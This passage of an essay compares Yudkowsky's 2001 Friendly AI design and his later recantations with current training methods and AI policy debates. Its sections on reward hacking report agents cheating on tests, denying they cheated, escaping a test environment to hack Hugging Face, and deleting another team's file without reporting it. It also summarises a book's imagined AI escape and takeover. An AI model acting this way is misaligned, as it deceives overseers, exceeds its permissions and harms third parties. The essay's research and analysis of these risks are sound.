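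He gave no calculation for those numbers, but an example illustrates the logic. If each project independently has a 95% chance of taking enough care, the chance that every project does so is about 60% with ten projects and 0.6% with a hundred.

Deep learning matches much of this branch. Programmers choose what to reward, and training produces internal machinery that nobody designed and nobody fully understands. The hardware also exists. Even on Yudkowsky's older and higher estimate of 10^17 operations per second for a human-level mind, a thousand such minds would need 10^20, which is roughly the peak speed of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

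But training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then changes all the weights to improve it, rather than mutating them blindly. It also starts from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains far more about human values than a chess tournament does. And most models do not have to beat and replace their rivals to reproduce, unlike the programs in an evolutionary tournament.

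The number of leading projects is much closer to ten than to a hundred. So far, however, carelessness has not brought the advantage Yudkowsky feared. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the strongest models, and their models also cheat least in the tests described below. Preventing cheating pays for itself because customers want agents that do the job they asked for, but other kinds of care, such as delaying a powerful model for months to study it, may not.

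### How models get their values now

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that people will choose the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), so a two-point lead gives a probability of about 88%. Training then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. Companies also train models on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

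In 2022 Anthropic introduced a variation called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and an AI makes many of the comparisons. In the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, Anthropic explains the reasons behind much of its guidance and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even where Claude believes it knows better.

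Explaining the reasons is fairly close to teaching shapers. In the 2001 design, the AI defers because it is uncertain. Asking a model to defer whatever it believes is a different approach, and arguably a better response to the problem of fully updated deference. But it works only if training has actually produced that deference, and the network contains no separate list of supergoals that anyone could check.

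For the same reason, correction works differently. A user who tells a model that it has misunderstood its purpose may change what it does in that conversation, but its weights don't change until the company retrains it. The reward model uses human judgements as evidence, while the main model learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly. This is close to the failure Yudkowsky warned about, in which the AI pursues the signal that adjusts its goals.

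Yudkowsky thought that a young AI's guesses about moral philosophy would probably be useless, and might still be useless when a takeoff first became possible. Current language models do very well at this, having learned a great deal about human moral judgement by learning to predict text. They can correctly interpret an instruction to love their mommy and daddy, though nobody built shaper/anchor semantics into them. Contrary to his expectation, more computing power helped with this part of Friendliness.

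### Wireheading and reward hacking

Yudkowsky used "wireheading" for a failure in which an AI replaces its goal with the indicator of success, as Eurisko's self-crediting rule had done. He thought a well-designed AI would avoid this because it would judge imagined futures by its present goals. It would therefore see a future in which it had a huge pleasure counter but had achieved nothing as undesirable.

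Reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly, is the closest thing to wireheading that researchers now measure. It is broader than wireheading because the model usually tampers with something outside itself. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a serious case from July 2026. A group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

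The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free some space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

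The scores show that companies can make cheating rare on tasks like these without anything resembling the 2001 architecture, but also that a model can be capable enough to sell and still cheat half the time. These results don't refute Yudkowsky's argument about wireheading, because it applies to an AI that actually judges its actions by a goal outside itself, and training on scores does not reliably produce such an AI.

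Models do not seem to cheat mainly because they don't know what people want. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that most of the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Telling the models not to cheat, listing what was forbidden and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning.

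An AI with working external reference semantics would have taken the instruction as strong evidence about its goal. These models treated it as one influence among several, including others from training. The habit may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA describes an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Yudkowsky expected a community of Friendly AIs to watch one another for signs of failure, and thought it very unlikely that a dangerous fault could build up unnoticed. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so as a group, so putting several agents together is not a safeguard in itself. Today's agents are not Friendly AIs in Yudkowsky's sense, so he could say they never met his conditions.

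## What Yudkowsky withdrew and what he kept

Yudkowsky had given up the 2001 design long before there were models like these to compare with it. He tells visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. *Creating Friendly AI* falls just inside that limit, but the disclaimer is too broad to show what he changed his mind about. On the same page, he says he works on AI that could rewrite and improve itself, which is the document's central idea.

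Yudkowsky gave a much fuller account in four essays from September 2008. They belong to *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a sequence of twelve essays about his intellectual history. In it he refers to his younger selves by year, as Eliezer1997 or Eliezer2001.

### A mistake from before the document

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky rejects his 1997 belief that a superintelligence would find out what was right and then do it. His argument went roughly like this. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot favour one choice over another. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on it for thousands of years, so they should build something cleverer to work it out. He took the objection that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity to mean either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing was right.

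The cancelling step works and, as Yudkowsky points out, would work equally well if every outcome were worth 100. The mistake was to assume that any mind that discovered what it should do would feel bound to do it. An AI could understand human morality perfectly and not be motivated to act on it. The models that kept cheating after Kouremetis told them not to are a mild example.

Yudkowsky has said that he made this mistake at sixteen and didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He began writing about Friendliness at about that age, so *Creating Friendly AI* was already a partial correction.

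### What he rejected in the document itself

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky writes that he corrected his mistake too gradually. He recalls that in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless. He could therefore admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without having to rethink everything that followed from the mistake. He had dropped the assumption that AI could not be dangerous, but he still wanted to share research openly and start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

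The 2001 text contains stronger warnings than this account suggests. In it, Yudkowsky calls AI an existential risk and says that most forms of unFriendly AI would cause human extinction. He may have misremembered, since he admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he can't stand reading his old writing and isn't sure what happened in which year. He may also have acknowledged the danger in writing without feeling it. He later compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

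*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how Yudkowsky came to take the danger seriously. In 2002 he had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thinking or evolution. With three examples instead of two, he saw that each one pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

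This description removed the temptation to imagine a wise mind that would question a bad goal, because the process steers towards whatever goal it is given. Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was now sure that a superintelligence could pursue something as pointless as paperclips, whereas in 2001 he had been unsure and had recommended Friendliness as a precaution.

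*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates Yudkowsky's realisation to late 2002. There he rejects the belief that bears most directly on *Creating Friendly AI*, which was that, with time short, it was wisest to press ahead on the best available understanding. He had argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking. Looking back, he thought that mistake would have killed him, however good the argument was. Being the most careful project in the field would not have helped either, because the difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on how well anyone else is doing.

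Yudkowsky decided he had to say "I'm not ready", but a few months later he was still looking for programmers, and he still expected his institute, or something like it, to build a Friendly AI eventually.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the original post that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing "is the AI", so Friendliness was not a module to add to it. This was a big change from 2001, when he expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth of the programming effort.

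Legg's forecast has held up well. Companies have built powerful AI while their methods for aligning it remain imperfect, and Yudkowsky's institute was not among the builders. But Legg was predicting who would build it first, and Yudkowsky no longer saw any value in being first with the wrong design.

### A new definition of Friendliness

By then he had also replaced the 2001 account of what Friendliness is. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

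Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to make the same kind of correction for whole moral outlooks, including changes of mind that would take people years of argument.

The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference was, as well as how many people held it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. In the first version of the proposal, the AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. Where people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down.

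Some of the older design survives in the 2004 model. The programmers still don't have to get everything right, because people's extrapolated wishes could include replacing the whole scheme. Yudkowsky saw the foundations of the new model in his earlier work, though he said his younger self's theory was "not even close" to right. The main difference is that the 2001 AI would start from its programmers' statements and try to work back to the causes of their judgements, whereas the 2004 AI would start from humanity as a whole.

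He had also come to think that the hardest part was building an AI whose goal, as the machine actually represents it, would not lead it to kill everyone by default. He now considered choosing a good goal only moderately difficult. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is clearer than the 2001 account about what the AI should try to find out, but it doesn't give a method for doing so. In his example, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would take what it knew about Fred's brain and do "something complicated". He also had no proof that people's wishes would converge. He revised part of the proposal within two days and warned that he might scrap it in 2005. By 2017 his institute was aiming for something much more modest, an AI just capable enough to end the period of greatest danger.

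### From building it to banning it

Yudkowsky's biggest reversal was on policy, and it came much later than the others. In the last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued against regulating AI and against "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop it at all. He preferred "selective support", choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2001 | Yudkowsky in 2023–2025 |
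|---|---|---|
| Can the world agree to stop? | No, humanity is not united enough | It has to, through an international treaty |
| Who should restrain AI projects? | Other researchers, by informal pressure | Governments, by force if necessary |
| Should AI research be open? | Yes, so that good ideas spread | No, publishing more efficient methods should be illegal |
| Who should build superintelligence? | His own institute, as soon as possible | Nobody, with anything like current methods |

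In 2001 Yudkowsky expected politicians to choose rules that sounded safe, such as unbreakable laws of robotics, and thought a court could not check what mattered. He wrote that a law can make programmers write code that looks modular but not understand modularity. He thought a review board would be useful only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that it would get in the way of all the others.

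Yudkowsky wanted the world to give up nuclear weapons as a test before it tried to relinquish AI. He argued that if law-abiding countries stopped developing AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until a less scrupulous country, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement, could build an AI.

Yudkowsky kept these arguments when he withdrew the others. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that what he used to say about governments and Friendly AI "still seems pretty true". In a 2016 interview for Scientific American, he still saw no law that could delay AI for very long.

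In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that violated it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

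Yudkowsky's later support for halting AI development is less of a change in reasoning than it looks. In the 2001 chapter, he complained that frightened people would choose a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction over the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first option is much worse because its total risk is 85.5%. But suppose, for illustration, that going ahead with AI carries a 99% risk. By the same calculation, a halt with only a 5% chance of working would cut the total risk to about 94%, so it would be worth trying even if it would probably fail. Yudkowsky could therefore come to support a halt by becoming much more pessimistic about building AI, without becoming more optimistic about governments.

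A halt may also be more practical than he expected in 2001. The most capable models need large clusters of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, so inspectors would know where to look. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a project needs. If that number fell by a factor of three each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about five after nine years, which is below the limit in the book. The proposal therefore relies heavily on its ban on publishing research, which would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

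In 2023 Yudkowsky said that alignment would not be solved in a few years, and that he hoped people could use the time gained by a halt to make humans more intelligent. He had already written in December 2002 that he would like to see organisations work on this, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year to get it started. He stayed with AI because nobody was offering the money.

### What he kept

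Yudkowsky never stopped expecting recursive self-improvement. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written at the end of his 2008 debate with Hanson, he predicted that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, and that its values might drift as it did so. Eventually it would become clever enough to change itself without further drift, and whatever values it had by then would be permanent.

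Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI's values would survive a billion self-modifications in a row, which nobody knows how to give for a neural network. Even if each change had only an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the values, they would survive all of them only about 37% of the time. To reach 99%, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

Yudkowsky was still making the general claim in 2016. That year Econlib published the economist Bryan Caplan's reply to a list of Yudkowsky's views, including the view that even an AI built to make paperclips would want to improve itself, gain control of resources and hide its intentions until it was nearly certain to win. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found much of the rest too full of jargon to judge.

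Yudkowsky also kept the view that the first attempt must succeed, in a harsher form. In 2001 he expected that the programmers would have to get the machinery for correcting mistakes right, and that the AI would then help them with the rest. By 2022 he no longer had a design for an AI that would help. In a list of reasons to expect disaster, published that year, he wrote that the first attempt to align a dangerously capable AI has to work, because people will not be alive to make another.

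Yudkowsky still expects AI to advance quickly, but he relies on that expectation less. The 2022 list includes his old route to nanotechnology through mail-order proteins. He also cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within days, as a reason to expect AI to move quickly past people. The imaginary takeover in the 2025 book is slower. The AI escapes from its company, gathers money and human helpers, releases a disease, and becomes a full superintelligence only near the end. Yudkowsky and Soares have also said their case does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

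Yudkowsky's revised argument is harder to refute with evidence of a gradual takeoff. If programmers have years to fix their mistakes, he needs a new reason to think they will fail, and his reason is that people understand little about the goals that training produces. This fits deep learning better than the idea of an AI rewriting its source code overnight, but a gradual takeoff would also give researchers time to learn from weaker systems. The main dispute is whether those lessons will carry over to a system that could defeat the researchers.

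### Did he recant the right things?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky acknowledged only some of his mistakes. Garfinkel says Yudkowsky's essays about his early life explain why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI, but do not address his failed forecasts for nanotechnology and AI or his misplaced confidence in his own technical ideas.

That is a fair description of the 2008 essays, although in September 2008 most of the forecasts had not yet failed, and his deadline for nanotechnology was still two years away. The stronger complaint is about his later writing, where he has discussed the failed forecasts only a little. In a 2021 essay written partly as a dialogue, Yudkowsky made fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted a self-improving AI by 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. He did not mention his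 later and worse forecast of 2008. He has mostly stopped naming years, which avoids more such errors but makes his views harder to check.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about 20 when he made these forecasts, that the institute had called its date "only a guess", and that he had disowned the texts many times. One compared them to an embarrassing school essay. His youth is a reason to give the forecasts less weight, and someone who admits a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but the forecasts are still part of his record. Garfinkel also pointed out that few people of that age decide that a technology will soon kill everyone, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it.

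The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a better objection. He argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who does original work, and that most people with clean records have made no large claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight.

As an example, Ngo supposed that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and giving it 30% of the weight produces 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That is only double everyone else's estimate, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change which projects to fund.

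Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the differences are often far larger. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps only in the one future in 10,000 where people survive AI, so the work loses nearly all its long-term value. If the risk is 50%, it loses half. Ngo is right that originality deserves credit, but Shah's example shows why someone dividing a budget also needs roughly accurate probabilities.

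In later reflections on the post, Garfinkel conceded that it had not properly supported its main claim, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other established researchers. Garfinkel also conceded that the post should have explained the choice of examples, and that one of them, about a theoretical argument from the 2010s, perhaps did not belong there. On takeoff, Garfinkel now claimed only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast one.

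Garfinkel still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and thought the forecast of extinction by nanotechnology was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI. The two forecasts do resemble each other, but less than they did in 2022, because AI is now helping to speed up its own development.
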